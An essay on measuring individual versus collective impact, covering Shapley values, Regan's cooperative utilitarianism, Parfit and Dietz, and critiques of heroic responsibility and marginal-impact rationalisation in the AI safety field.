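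Even correct counterfactuals don't always lead a group to its best plan. Suppose each of Parfit's four rescuers could save fifty people alone. They would save 200 people by splitting up, but only 100 by joining the mission. If each correctly expects the other three to join, each will join too, because leaving would save fifty people but doom a hundred. The group then saves a hundred fewer people than it could have, though no one has made an error. To do better, the rescuers have to change their plans together. The example contradicts the 2026 essay's claim that such cases stop being a problem once people work out the counterfactuals carefully.

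In the discussion below the essay, Manheim conceded that Shapley values are the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, and edited the essay to reflect that. But Manheim still objected that "just model counterfactuals better" amounts to telling people to get the right answer without advising them how to cooperate.

### Benefits that come in steps

An individual's impact is especially hard to estimate when a contribution achieves nothing until enough others have been made. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) gives the example of a rock that two farmers can lift together but neither can lift alone. The first farmer to take hold of it achieves nothing. A farmer who concluded that the next worker would also achieve nothing would never hire anyone, and the rocks would not get moved.

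Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators make much the same mistake, which they call "myopic marginalism". Evaluators work out what past donations achieved and assume the next dollar will achieve about as much. That is reasonable for bed nets, since the next net does roughly as much good as the last, but not for campaigns to change a custom or a law. Foot-binding lasted for a thousand years in China, then disappeared within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Shortly before then, an evaluator looking at past results would have concluded that further effort would achieve almost nothing.

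Suppose a campaign for an AI safety law has spent $10 million over five years and the law has not passed. Its measured return is zero, but another $1 million might win the last few votes. If the law then passes, the campaign's average return will look excellent, although a further $1 million may achieve nothing more.

One more ratification can change the counterfactual impact of every country that ratifies a treaty. Suppose a treaty is worth 600 units to the world and takes effect once 60 countries ratify it. If exactly 60 do, each has a counterfactual impact of 600. If one more joins, every country's impact falls to zero, while the Shapley value of each country that ratifies only falls from 10 units to 9.8. Shapley values are therefore a steadier way to share the credit, but they are a poor guide for a country deciding whether to ratify. If 59 countries have ratified and the sixtieth would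 lose 50 units by joining them, its 10-unit share is less than that loss, even though its ratification would bring the world 600 units.

When supporters differ in size, each one's Shapley value depends on how often it would tip the result. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats with two parties of 48 and four parties of one, where a law needs 51 votes. Each large party has a Shapley value of 0.3 and each tiny one 0.1, so a party with 1 per cent of the seats gets 10 per cent of the credit. But if all six parties vote for the law, it would have passed without any one of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

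Serrano can do this calculation because the rules fix the number of votes. Côté and Steuwer argue that the Shapley value doesn't help a donor who wants to change a custom, because calculating it requires knowing what every group of contributors would have achieved. With 20 contributors there are more than a million such groups. Nobody knows in advance how many people must abandon a custom before the rest follow. In a legislature the number of votes is public, but nobody knows how much campaigning it takes to win them. Côté and Steuwer allow for some exceptions, such as a water treatment plant, where engineers can estimate the fixed cost that must be met before anyone gets clean water.

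A donor who doesn't know where the step is can still estimate the chance that the next grant will be pivotal, as with a signature on the open letter. If a law is equally likely to need any number of further grants from 1 to 100, that chance is 1 per cent. If the range runs to 1,000, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Côté and Steuwer are right that so little information can't support a precise ranking of charities. They conclude, more modestly, that evaluators should admit how poorly their methods distinguish among the best charities. A campaign's low measured return may reflect the method more than the campaign, but this possibility isn't evidence that the campaign will succeed.

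### Praise, payment and choice

Sempere came to a more cautious view in the second essay, which separates several uses for a measure of impact: coordinating with others, rewarding or punishing people as examples to others, creating incentives, and dividing the proceeds of joint work. Sempere concedes that Shapley values are imperfect for the social uses.

Shapley values don't measure how much praise or blame people deserve. Suppose a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who supplies all the money and labour. If both the call and the work were necessary, Peter and Anna have equal Shapley values. They would also have equal values if they had split the cost and the work, though Peter would then deserve far more praise than for just making the call. Counterfactual impact can't separate the two cases either, because both people are necessary in each.

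It also excuses too much. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman changes whether he dies. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act alone changes nothing. Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms such as this one. The ten people who release GPT-2 are in a similar position. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a tenth of the damage, or 1 million units. This at least treats their acts as harmful, but it ignores what they knew or intended.

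The Shapley value is more useful for paying people after the fact, because the payments add up to what the group achieved. People can exploit payment by counterfactual impact. In a case from Sempere's second essay, one person kills a man whose life is worth 100 units and another revives him. The reviver has a counterfactual impact of 100, while the killer's is zero, because the victim would have come back anyway. The pair could repeat this and collect 100 units each time. Their Shapley values are −50 and 50, so together they would gain nothing.

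A funder who pays by Shapley value must first decide what counts as one contributor. In an example from Sempere's first essay, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a small charity's reminders bring in another 500,000 for $100,000. If the government counts as a single contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. Organisations can therefore increase their combined credit by splitting up.

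Someone choosing what to do needs to compare what would happen under each option, including how others would respond. A foundation awarding a prize for Victoria's gift can reasonably divide the money equally among her, the recruiter and the evaluator. But when deciding whether to renew the recruiter's grant, it should ask how much future donors would give if the recruiter closed.

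## Judging what a group does together

As Parfit's four rescuers showed, people can each make the best choice open to them and still do badly together. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, set out to find a moral theory that would prevent this. The short online summary *Co-operative Utilitarianism* presents the problem with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each decide whether to push a button. The results have these values:

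| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the result is worth 6. Whiff and Poof can each truthfully say that pushing would have made things worse, because the value would have fallen to 0. Each has a counterfactual impact of 6, the most he could have had given what the other did. But if both had pushed, the result would have been worth 10. Measuring each person's impact separately misses the other 4 units, because neither could have gained them alone.

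### Regan's cooperative utilitarianism

Regan thought that a good theory of what to do should pass two tests. Anyone who follows it should produce the best result they can, given what everyone else does. And if everyone follows it, they should produce the best result they could produce together. Act-utilitarianism, which requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, passes the test for individuals but fails the test for groups, because Whiff and Poof both obey it when neither pushes. A rule of doing whatever would be best if everyone did it fails the test for individuals, because Whiff would have to push even if he knew that Poof wouldn't, and the result would be 0.

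Regan therefore looked for an "adaptable" theory, meaning that however many people follow it, they produce the best result they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. He proved that no theory that judges only which acts people perform can be adaptable. Suppose neither man pushes his button. Under an adaptable theory, they can't both be acting rightly, because together they could have had 10. At least one of them, say Whiff, must therefore be required to push while Poof does nothing. But if Whiff did so, he would get 0 when he could have had 6.

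Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, adds a procedure in which each person identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, both push. If Poof won't push whatever happens, Whiff shouldn't push either.

The procedure also works for larger groups. In another of Regan's examples, 100 people could help to produce a benefit that needs 60 of them. Suppose that taking part means giving something up, that 50 people are willing to cooperate, and that 15 others will take part for their own reasons. The 50 should then supply 45 participants and leave five free for other work. If only five others were taking part, the total could reach only 55, so all 50 should do something else.

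The difficult step is identifying the cooperators. Whether Poof will cooperate may depend on whether he expects Whiff to, and Whiff faces the same question about Poof. Regan argued at length that his theory wasn't circular, but he also said his main concern was theory, not practice.

### Parfit on what each does and what we do

Derek Parfit, who read Regan's manuscript for the publisher, thought its new theory was unnecessary. In 1984 he had argued that the two gunmen who shoot the same man act wrongly because of what they do together. But in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew the claim that people sometimes need to consider the effects of a group's acts to decide what each of them should do.

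Parfit's alternative was to ask separately what each person should do and what the group should do. Whiff takes Poof's choice as given when he asks what he should do, but not when the two of them ask what they should do together. So if neither pushes, each has acted rightly but together they have acted wrongly, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. On this view, nobody is to blame, since Parfit thought that only individuals could deserve blame or make decisions.

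Whiff therefore needs a good prediction of what Poof will do. If he thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing has an expected value of 5, compared with 3 for not pushing. He should push whenever he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above 37.5 per cent. Poof can work this out too, which gives Whiff more reason to expect Poof to push.

People who can't communicate may even do best by aiming for the second-best outcome. Parfit imagines two rescuers who must each choose one of three options without knowing the other's choice. They save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and nobody if their choices differ. A is the sensible choice because it stands out, whereas someone who guesses between B and C will fail to match the other rescuer's choice at least half the time.

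Parfit described groups that are doing badly as being at different places on a map. One person who changes course alone makes no difference in a "flat valley" and makes things worse on a "lower peak". Whiff and Poof are on a lower peak when neither pushes.

The ten people who each publish GPT-2 in Sempere's example are in a flat valley, so any one of them can hold back without doing harm. Suppose each of the other nine independently has an even chance of holding back. The chance that all nine hold back is 1 in 512, so with 10 million units at stake, one more release does about 20,000 units of expected damage. If each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the expected damage is about 3.9 million units. Anyone who counts this way will hold back unless their own release would bring a large enough benefit or they are certain that somebody else will publish. The usual excuse, that the others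 will publish anyway, requires much more confidence about the others than people normally have.

### Does effective altruism need collective obligations?

Alexander Dietz (2016) agrees that individuals can fail together without any of them making a mistake, and concludes that the group has made one. In *What We Together Ought to Do*, he imagines two industrialists who each own a supply of a chemical. If both release it, they reverse global warming. If neither does, millions of people die. If only one does, the result is far worse than global warming. Suppose each will refuse whatever the other does. Neither can improve matters by acting differently, yet it seems obvious that they shouldn't both refuse. Dietz argues that the pair has a reason to act, which gives each member a reason to do his part only if the other will do his.

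Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, applies the argument to charity. Two donors can each support either GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, or a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors support the lobbyists, the restrictions end and millions of people escape poverty, but one gift alone achieves nothing. When both support GiveDirectly, each has done the most good possible given the other's choice, which is all that effective altruism requires. Dietz concludes that the philosophy of effective altruism is incomplete, because it should also address what its members can do together.

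Adding this obligation wouldn't contradict the advice to individuals. Whenever a group achieves the best possible result, each member has done the best they could, because if any member could have done better, the group could have too. Dietz suggests that groups reach that result through "team reasoning", in which people choose an action because it is their part in the group's best plan.

Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, doubts that team reasoning makes any practical difference. A donor should reason as a member of a team only if the other donor will do the same. But a donor who knows that already has an ordinary reason to support the lobbyists, since the other gift will make this one effective. Real donors can also talk to each other, and Broi points out that an individual can contact the other donor, which may have higher expected value than giving to GiveDirectly straight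 away.

Real campaigns rarely resemble the example either. Dietz wondered whether effective altruists should have spent their money opposing Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016. When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation, had donated about $25 million to charities. He acknowledged that Hillary Clinton lost even though her campaign outspent Trump's by about $370 million. Broi replies that a donor to such a well-funded campaign would expect one gift to raise the chance of victory slightly and many gifts to raise it roughly in proportion or by less, with no sharp jump that only a group could produce.

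Broi is right that individuals can often solve the problem by themselves, but they have to notice it first. A donor who compares two charities has no reason to contact another donor until they ask what two donors could achieve together. Thinking about the group reveals options that the donor can then judge by the difference each would make.

Broi's own criticism of effective altruism supports this. The movement's researchers usually assume diminishing returns, so they recommend the best use of the next dollar, then the next best, and so on. Suppose an ordinary charity does 0.6 units of good with one donor's money and 1 unit with two donors' money, while a reform campaign does no good with one donor's money and 2 units with two donors' money. Two donors who follow the usual method will both fund the charity and see no reason to save or pool their money. Broi claims only that the movement might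 overlook such a reform, not that one is available.

### Single-player thinking and free riding

People can get stuck in the same way when they divide up jobs. Suppose Priya and Tom both want to reduce existential risk, and would do this much good in two vacant posts:

| | Research post | Policy post |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 8 |
| Tom | 9 | 3 |

If Priya takes the research post and Tom takes the policy post, they do 13 units of good. If they swap, they do 17. But neither should move alone. If only Priya moved, the research post would be empty and the total would be about 8. If only Tom moved, the total would be about 10. The swap also requires Priya to give up the job she does best, which she would be unlikely to consider if she thought only about her own work.

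80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach" for such cases. People who share aims work out how best to distribute everyone among the available roles, then try to move the group closer to that distribution. Single-player thinking is still reasonable when other people won't respond to what one does. For example, if the other donors in a field give out of emotional attachment, their donations probably won't depend on anyone else's, so a newcomer can fund the best project they leave out.

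Cooperation is harder between people with different values. Effective altruists look for neglected problems, and some people in the movement worry that this is free riding on the people who fund popular ones. Suppose an AI safety donor and a conservationist each have $1 million. Each can fund either a favourite cause, which is worth 10 to that donor and nothing to the other, or climate policy, which is worth 7 to both. If both fund climate policy, each gets 14. If both fund their favourites, each gets 10. But whatever the other does, each gains 3 by switching from climate policy to the favourite. An effective altruist who avoids climate policy because other people already fund it benefits from their spending without contributing.

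How serious this charge is depends on the numbers. If the AI safety donor's own cause is worth 700 to them, they would give up 700 to get 14 by cooperating. The charge is also weaker against existential risk work than against most causes, because existential risk work supplies a public good that few others fund and that also benefits the conservationist.

A similar worry applies to ordinary civic duties. Sarah Weiler, who criticised the belief that a few people have most of the impact, thinks people should more often ask how to be part of the collectively rational solution, even if their own action will change almost nothing. One of her examples is discussing public affairs at the dinner table. A healthy democracy may need most citizens to do this, though one of them stopping would hardly affect it.

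A commenter replied that her principle would recommend thousands of actions, far more than anyone has time for. Without estimates of impact, people might choose among them by emotional attachment or prestige. Some collective efforts also allow exceptions. Measles vaccination, for example, works at 95 per cent coverage, so people with a medical reason can go without. But people are poor judges of whether they deserve an exemption themselves, which is a reason for the group to set the exceptions.

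### Choosing for more people than oneself

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who has worked on AI at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposes the broader rule that people should assume they are choosing for "a significantly wider range of people than just yourself". He distrusts arguments about marginal impact much as he would distrust an investor who plans to profit from a bubble and sell before it bursts. In both cases, other people's decisions are closely tied to one's own, and everyone who joins makes the bubble bigger.

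One of Ngo's examples is the launch of ChatGPT. He expects that the team justified it by assuming someone else would release something similar. But the people most likely to do so were other researchers who said they were motivated by safety and who used the same excuse.

Ngo gives six reasons for the rule, some stronger than others. A choice may set a norm for the field, and other people may copy it because they trust the person or because it makes the behaviour more acceptable. These are effects of the choice, so a careful estimate of counterfactual impact would already include them. They also depend on other people finding out about the choice, which they may not do when the choice is to hold something back. One commenter said that in early 2023 his research group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and decided not to write about them. The group got almost no credit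 for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

A further reason, which applies even to secret choices, is that people with similar training and information often reach similar decisions. A researcher who decides to publish a dangerous result therefore has some evidence that others like them will too. Under evidential decision theory, this evidence should affect the choice, but under causal decision theory it shouldn't, because holding back wouldn't cause anyone else to hold back. Even on the evidential view, the choice is evidence only about people who reason in much the same way. Ngo's Kantian reason, that people should act on principles they could want everyone to follow, covers a much wider group and doesn't depend on effects.

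The other two reasons are weaker. Ngo thinks it is more important to avoid underestimating one's influence than overestimating it. He also thinks that people who are right about one major problem are more likely to be right about others, so their work may matter more than most. Both are reasons to take a decision seriously, but making every option ten times as important doesn't change which one is best.

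The rule can go wrong when imitation would be harmful. In David Manheim's vaccine example, when a vaccine is worth 3, one attempt has a net value of 0.5 but three have a net value of −0.375. If each team imagined choosing the same action for all three teams, it would compare three attempts with none and stay out, so no team would make the single attempt that was worthwhile.

Choosing a plan for the group avoids this, because a plan can give people different parts. The teams could draw lots to decide which of them tries. If they can't communicate, each could try with 37 per cent probability, which gives an average net value of about 0.27, roughly half of what they would get by coordinating.

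The rule can also be dangerous when others won't cooperate. An industrialist who releases his chemical because both industrialists ought to would cause the catastrophe if the other didn't release his. Ngo admits that his rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, but advises them to apply it too often rather than too rarely. That advice is sensible when acting alone does little harm, but when acting alone would make things worse, people should first find out who else is willing to act, as Regan recommended.

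### Who belongs to the group

The best plan depends on whose results count. A group that persuades a biologist to leave pandemic prevention for AI safety has gained a researcher, but the wider effort to prevent extinction may have gained nothing. Similarly, rushing to build advanced AI first may be the best plan for a country, given what its rivals are doing, even though every country would be safer if they all slowed down.

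Humanity is the right group for assessing work on existential risk, since everyone shares the outcome. But the people who can act on a common plan are usually a much smaller group. Some philosophers think a group must be organised to have obligations, while others think that strangers who witness an attack in a subway car, or humanity as a whole, can have them too. Dietz thinks effective altruist organisations could qualify even on the strict view, and the whole movement could on a looser one. Broi doubts that the whole movement agrees enough, especially about politics, to count as a single agent, though part of it might.

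In *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Toby Ord applies the idea to all of humanity, suggesting that a civilisation can have virtues and vices much as a person can. Humanity shows imprudence by neglecting risks to its entire future, and impatience by putting the present generation far ahead of later ones.

But a civilisation has nobody to decide for it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Broi quotes, made a similar point in defence of effective altruism: "I am neither a community nor a state". Humanity can't resolve to change the way a person can when they realise they have been imprudent, and someone who accepts Ord's criticism still has to decide which job to take. The criticism may still be true, because on Parfit's account people can act wrongly together even if none of them deserves blame. Ord's comparison also helps to show what humanity lacks, such as a way to commit itself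 to a safeguard that would benefit every country.

### What remains for the individual

Someone who knows the best plan for their group still needs to know whether enough others will follow it. Collins (2019), in *Beyond individualism*, argues that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate and to help their groups fulfil the groups' duties. A conditional promise is a safe way to signal. If each industrialist signs a binding contract to release his chemical only when the other does, neither risks the catastrophe. In Regan's example of 100 people, each person could sign a pledge that takes effect only once 60 have signed.

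People sometimes break their promises, so a good plan includes some spare participants. If 60 people are needed and each is 99 per cent likely to turn up, 60 volunteers will succeed only 55 per cent of the time. With 62 volunteers, the chance rises to 98 per cent, even though the two extra people will usually not be needed. Once several more have joined, another volunteer adds almost nothing and should look for other work.

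If too few people will take part, each person should do whatever is best given what the others will actually do. If Poof refuses to push his button, Whiff should not push his either, and he may do more good by trying to change Poof's mind.

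## The charge that AI safety thinks too much about individual impact

Some critics within the AI safety community think that asking what difference one person makes has led the whole field astray. Their complaints come from different people, but they fit together as an argument:

1. The field's career advice, funding and culture tell people to maximise the difference they personally make.
2. This encourages people to feel personally responsible for whether humanity survives.
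3. Claims about marginal difference, meaning what one more person or dollar would change, are so flexible that people can use them to justify whatever brings them money, status or power.
4. The field therefore makes worse choices than it would if its members thought more about what they should do together.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about self-serving justifications and weakest for the claim that a more collective outlook would have led to better choices.

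### How common the habit is

The charge applies most clearly to career advice, since 80,000 Hours built its early guidance around what would happen if the reader didn't take a particular job. But its later articles warn against single-player thinking, which treats other people's actions as fixed, so the charge is less true of them.

Research culture has varied more. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment group, chose problems by asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. That question has little to do with anyone's marginal impact. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that as effective altruism's influence grew, researchers came to justify their work much more directly by its consequences. This is one insider's memory, though nobody seriously disputed it in the long discussion below the essay.

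One critic of maximising thinks it has already left gaps in the field. In about 2014, some people who might now be computer science professors interested in AI safety decided to earn money and donate it instead. The field also lacks writers, designers and historians, because few people conclude that such a job is the best thing they could do. A reader replied that this was a failure to maximise properly, since a well-coordinated field would have wanted some professors. That is true, but it doesn't help much if people who each look for the best path keep failing to coordinate.

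### Heroic responsibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced the phrase "heroic responsibility" in his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Hermione is trying to stop bullying at school and thinks she has done her part once she tells a teacher. Harry replies that whatever happens is always her fault. He says that "someone else being in charge isn't an excuse", and neither is following the rules or trying her best. In his view, her job isn't finished until the other students are permanently safe.

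Some of Harry's advice is good. People who report a danger should care whether anyone acts on the report, and he doesn't tell Hermione to refuse help. But he never tells her when she has done enough, and he gives her no reason to respect the teacher's authority if it gets in her way.

Marginal reasoning probably doesn't encourage this attitude. Someone who estimates their own effect on the risk of extinction will usually get a tiny number, such as one in ten million, which ought to make them feel less responsible for the whole outcome. Some effective altruists want more heroic responsibility because they think marginal reasoning has made the movement timid. MIRI paid little attention to marginal impact, yet by Ngo's account it had the heroic ambition of building AGI itself. Marginal reasoning and heroic responsibility do both focus on what I should do and treat everyone else as background.

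People who feel that they must save the world can choose badly when the odds are long. They may accept a plan because it has "even a 1 per cent chance" of working, when the real chance is one in a million. If success would be worth a thousand ordinary careers, a 1 per cent chance of it is worth ten ordinary careers, but a one-in-a-million chance is worth only a thousandth of one.

Another critic worries about what happens when many people adopt the attitude at once. If 100 people each solved 1 per cent of a problem, they would solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent of it remains. The critic thinks such people take on too much, cut corners because everything feels urgent, and undervalue management and maintenance. They may also leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs would solve the whole problem.

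The percentages are invented, and a defender of heroic responsibility replied that they knew nobody who had left a useful job for that reason. The defender also thought that people who take too little responsibility do far more harm, though that harm is harder to see. The two disagreed less than it seemed, because the critic agreed that the wider world should care more and was advising only effective altruists, many of whom already feel responsible for a great deal.

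Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced AI. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, she writes that she often feels that saving the world is her job, and is angry with herself for not persuading more people. This feels like compassion and duty, but she calls it "a delusion of omnipotence". The delusion is tempting because it lets her believe she can win if she tries hard enough. In fact, a lot of people have to act well, and everyone could still die even if she does her best.

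Elmore thinks overresponsibility also leads to poor strategy. Volunteers at PauseAI US often become frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather hope that a tweet or video will go viral, because one person can make either in a few days. Her plan will take three to six years. She has an obvious interest in keeping volunteers at protests, and her plan would be too slow if the catastrophe came within three years. Still, someone who needs to solve the problem personally would understandably prefer projects they can finish alone.

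### Did it help cause the AI race?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks heroic responsibility, or something like it, has contributed to the race between AI companies. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence without the public's consent, and their leaders can each tell themselves they are saving the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could have used the same attitude to justify fighting the board that tried to dismiss him, if he believed the board was obstructing the company's mission.

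Dai's deeper objection is that boards, courts and divided powers limit the damage biased or malicious people can do, and someone willing to override a board to get the job done weakens that protection. That person is also in a poor position to complain when a worse person does the same.

One commenter replied that the companies' leaders are motivated more by power than by responsibility, and thought this especially true of Altman and less true of Elon Musk, at least in the past. The commenter argued that responsible people stay with a problem for years and turn down money or prestige, while people who want power move to whichever issue offers the most of it. Another commenter pointed out that founders often fight their boards without believing any theory about heroism. Yudkowsky's defenders added that he tells people to keep their moral limits even when that means failing.

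Dai asked how anyone could tell the two motives apart, and whether the difference matters if power corrupts people anyway. The answers relied on personal impressions, and neither side offered evidence that any founder would have behaved differently without the idea. When Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Musk, he wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". That sounds much more like an argument about marginal difference than like Harry's speech to Hermione.

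The commenter who blamed the desire for power also suggested that a strong sense of responsibility is fairly safe in someone whose power is narrow. Stanislav Petrov could confirm or dismiss a missile warning, but his post gave him little other power. A billionaire can do almost anything with their money, so many people have a reason to flatter or manipulate them.

### How marginal reasoning becomes an excuse

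Ngo thinks it is easy to rationalise almost any research as useful on the margin, because the future could go in so many ways. Suppose someone wants a well-paid job at an AI company and imagines ten equally likely scenarios. The job lowers the risk by one unit in four of them and raises it by one unit in the other six. On average it does harm:

(4 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.2.

If the applicant finds reasons to dismiss three of the bad scenarios, four good ones and three bad ones remain, and the average becomes +0.14. Each dismissal may seem reasonable by itself.

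In existential risk work, the chances of helping and harming may be nearly equal, so a small bias can make a harmful job look beneficial. The same bias would matter much less to someone buying malaria nets, who would overestimate the benefit but still do good.

People can also apply the counterfactual test to only the good or only the harm they do, which a commenter on *What just happened?* called "a kind of accounting fraud". Suppose a researcher's work at an AI company does 10 units of good and 12 of harm, and a replacement would have done nine-tenths of each. The researcher's counterfactual impact is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But if they take full credit for the good and discount the harm that a replacement would have done, they get 10 − 1.2 = 8.8.

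Honest people can make a similar mistake. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, pointed out in the same discussion that people see the effects of what they did more easily than the effects of what they chose not to do. In hindsight, they therefore tend to favour action, especially action that gave them more power to act again.

Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument. If AI research stalls while computer chips keep improving, a later breakthrough could run on a huge stock of chips and produce a sudden, dangerous jump. Some people in AI safety concluded that faster progress now would make later progress more gradual. Ngo complains that they used this argument to justify whichever kind of progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would slow AI down later. He recalls Altman arguing that better algorithms would reduce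 the overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang, he concluded that Altman had not been honest about his motives.

The overhang argument may still be correct, even if people use it insincerely. One of its defenders replied that faster progress now was always going to bring advanced AI sooner, and that the hoped-for benefit was slower progress through the most dangerous stage, when fewer chips would be available. But even a correct argument wouldn't explain why someone worried about too many chips would want to build more.

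Ngo admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. That admission is better evidence than his guesses about other people's motives, since honest disagreement might also explain their choices. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research has a sincere reason to worry less about making them more capable. Critics have incentives too. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian essays had probably won him more respect than working at OpenAI had.

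Marks suggested testing his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI company to read his research. If so, he probably isn't doing the research just to help Anthropic win. He added that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work has commercial value, and that this may be a bad sign.

### The stock market comparison

Ngo distrusts claims about marginal impact in the way he would distrust a plan to sell just before a stock market bubble bursts. If many investors have the same plan, they can't all sell first. An AI company that plans to lead a dangerous race and slow down just in time has a similar problem. Its rivals may be planning to do the same, and its own progress makes them hurry.

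The comparison fits plans to win the race better than it fits work to make AI safer. Researchers at two rival companies can both make their models safer, whereas two investors can't both sell to each other at the top of the market. Marks gave a similar answer when Ngo compared the AI race to the build-up to the First World War. He thought the comparison counted against people who want their own side to win, but not clearly against medics, or against engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians. Ngo thought Marks most resembled the engineers, whose work also makes their army more effective.

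The comparison is too generous to people at AI companies in one respect. An investor who sells too late loses money and learns of the mistake, but a researcher who misjudges the AI race still gets a salary while everyone shares the danger.

### Would rules work better?

Ngo wants the field to treat appeals to counterfactuals that nobody can check as rationalisation, unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising their own employer. Lukas, a critic in the discussion, agreed that rationalisation was common but saw no great alternative to estimating the consequences of different actions. He thought such strict norms would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies.

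People can also rationalise their choices by appealing to rules and virtues. Honesty might mean never telling a lie, or it might mean making sure others have an accurate picture of everything important. People who value integrity disagree about whether it forbids making AI more capable, so an ambitious person can choose the convenient interpretation. Thinkers who rejected calculations of consequences have not been reliably better judges either. Thomas Carlyle, for example, coined the phrase "dismal science" while defending slavery against economically minded utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill.

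A defender of rules answered that rules are harder to change once a community shares them. Someone who has publicly promised not to make AI more capable would have to break that promise openly to take a job doing so. Someone who judges by consequences can say that the evidence has changed, sometimes correctly. But another of Ngo's readers argued instead that if self-deception is the worry, people should prefer the standard methods of economics, because others can check the working much more easily than they can check a judgement about virtue.

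Whether a strict rule does better depends on how badly people judge their options and how many of those options are harmful. Suppose AI companies make 100 job offers, of which 30 would each do 10 units of good if accepted and the other 70 would each do 10 units of harm.

| How people decide | Good offers accepted | Harmful offers accepted | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
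| Judge carefully | 24 | 14 | +100 |
| Judge wishfully | 27 | 35 | −80 |

The wishful group accepts 90% of the good offers and half of the harmful ones, and would have done better to refuse them all. If the offers were evenly split between good and harmful, the same group would have a net gain of 200 units. Nobody knows the real proportions, so each side can find the other's position reckless.

One of Ngo's other proposals would help in either case. He wants people to say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, then admit it when one of those beliefs turns out to be false or their reasons change. Someone who joins a company because they expect it to stay behind its rivals would have to explain why they are still there after it takes the lead. They could still reason about their marginal impact, but they couldn't change their justification without saying so.

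### The defence of the field's record

Individual judgement served the field well when almost nobody else took AI seriously. A journalist who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 complained that speculation about AI was distracting people from the world's poor, and has since called that complaint a serious mistake. Attendees included Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Buck Shlegeris, a PayPal software engineer who went on to found the safety organisation Redwood Research. If they had waited for governments, insurers or most computer scientists to agree with them, they would have waited for years.

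People can be right about AI's importance without making it safer. Sceptics say that companies would have studied the inside of their models anyway, since customers don't want products that nobody understands. Marks defended safety work more directly by pointing out that today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor, and that they can help with research that is hard to score. He thinks past safety work deserves some of the credit. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks this was mostly luck.

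Marks said he would rethink his career if earlier alignment researchers had made things worse overall, and asked for a careful comparison of the good and harm they did. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals this would require. If that's right, Ngo can't use the record to prove that a more collective field would have done better. He largely accepts this, and says he mainly objects to how much people rationalised, regardless of the total harm.

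Distrust of institutions may also explain the field's individualism, and more simply than marginal reasoning does. *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* draws on conversations with about 100 people aged over 30 who worried about AI before that concern was common. Mainstream institutions had ignored or mocked them, and at least 30 of them had largely stopped trusting those institutions. The essay argues that they passed this distrust on to younger people, which encouraged small groups hostile to the rest of the world and to each other. It also argues that their experience was out of date, because the case for concern gets easier to make as AI improves.

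Some readers thought the older generation had simply learned how institutions behave, and cited the response to Covid-19. Another reader had found governments easier to influence during the pandemic than expected. Another objected that the field had put most of its money and labour into research and had hardly tried to persuade the public. These are impressions from inside the community. But if people chose individual strategies partly because they had nobody to act with, those strategies made more sense in 2015 than they do now.

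A commenter on *What just happened?* blamed the opposite problem, that nobody takes responsibility for the field as a whole. Many junior researchers copied Redwood's work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems without understanding the reasons for it, and partly wasted their time. Small grants and short training programmes pushed them to start experiments within days, when six weeks of reading first might have been better. These researchers needed to think more about what their own work would add. The commenter wondered whether a single large organisation should absorb many existing ones and assign people to tasks, but wasn't sure this would be an improvement. Such an organisation could fill the gaps, but a mistake by its leader would affect everyone.

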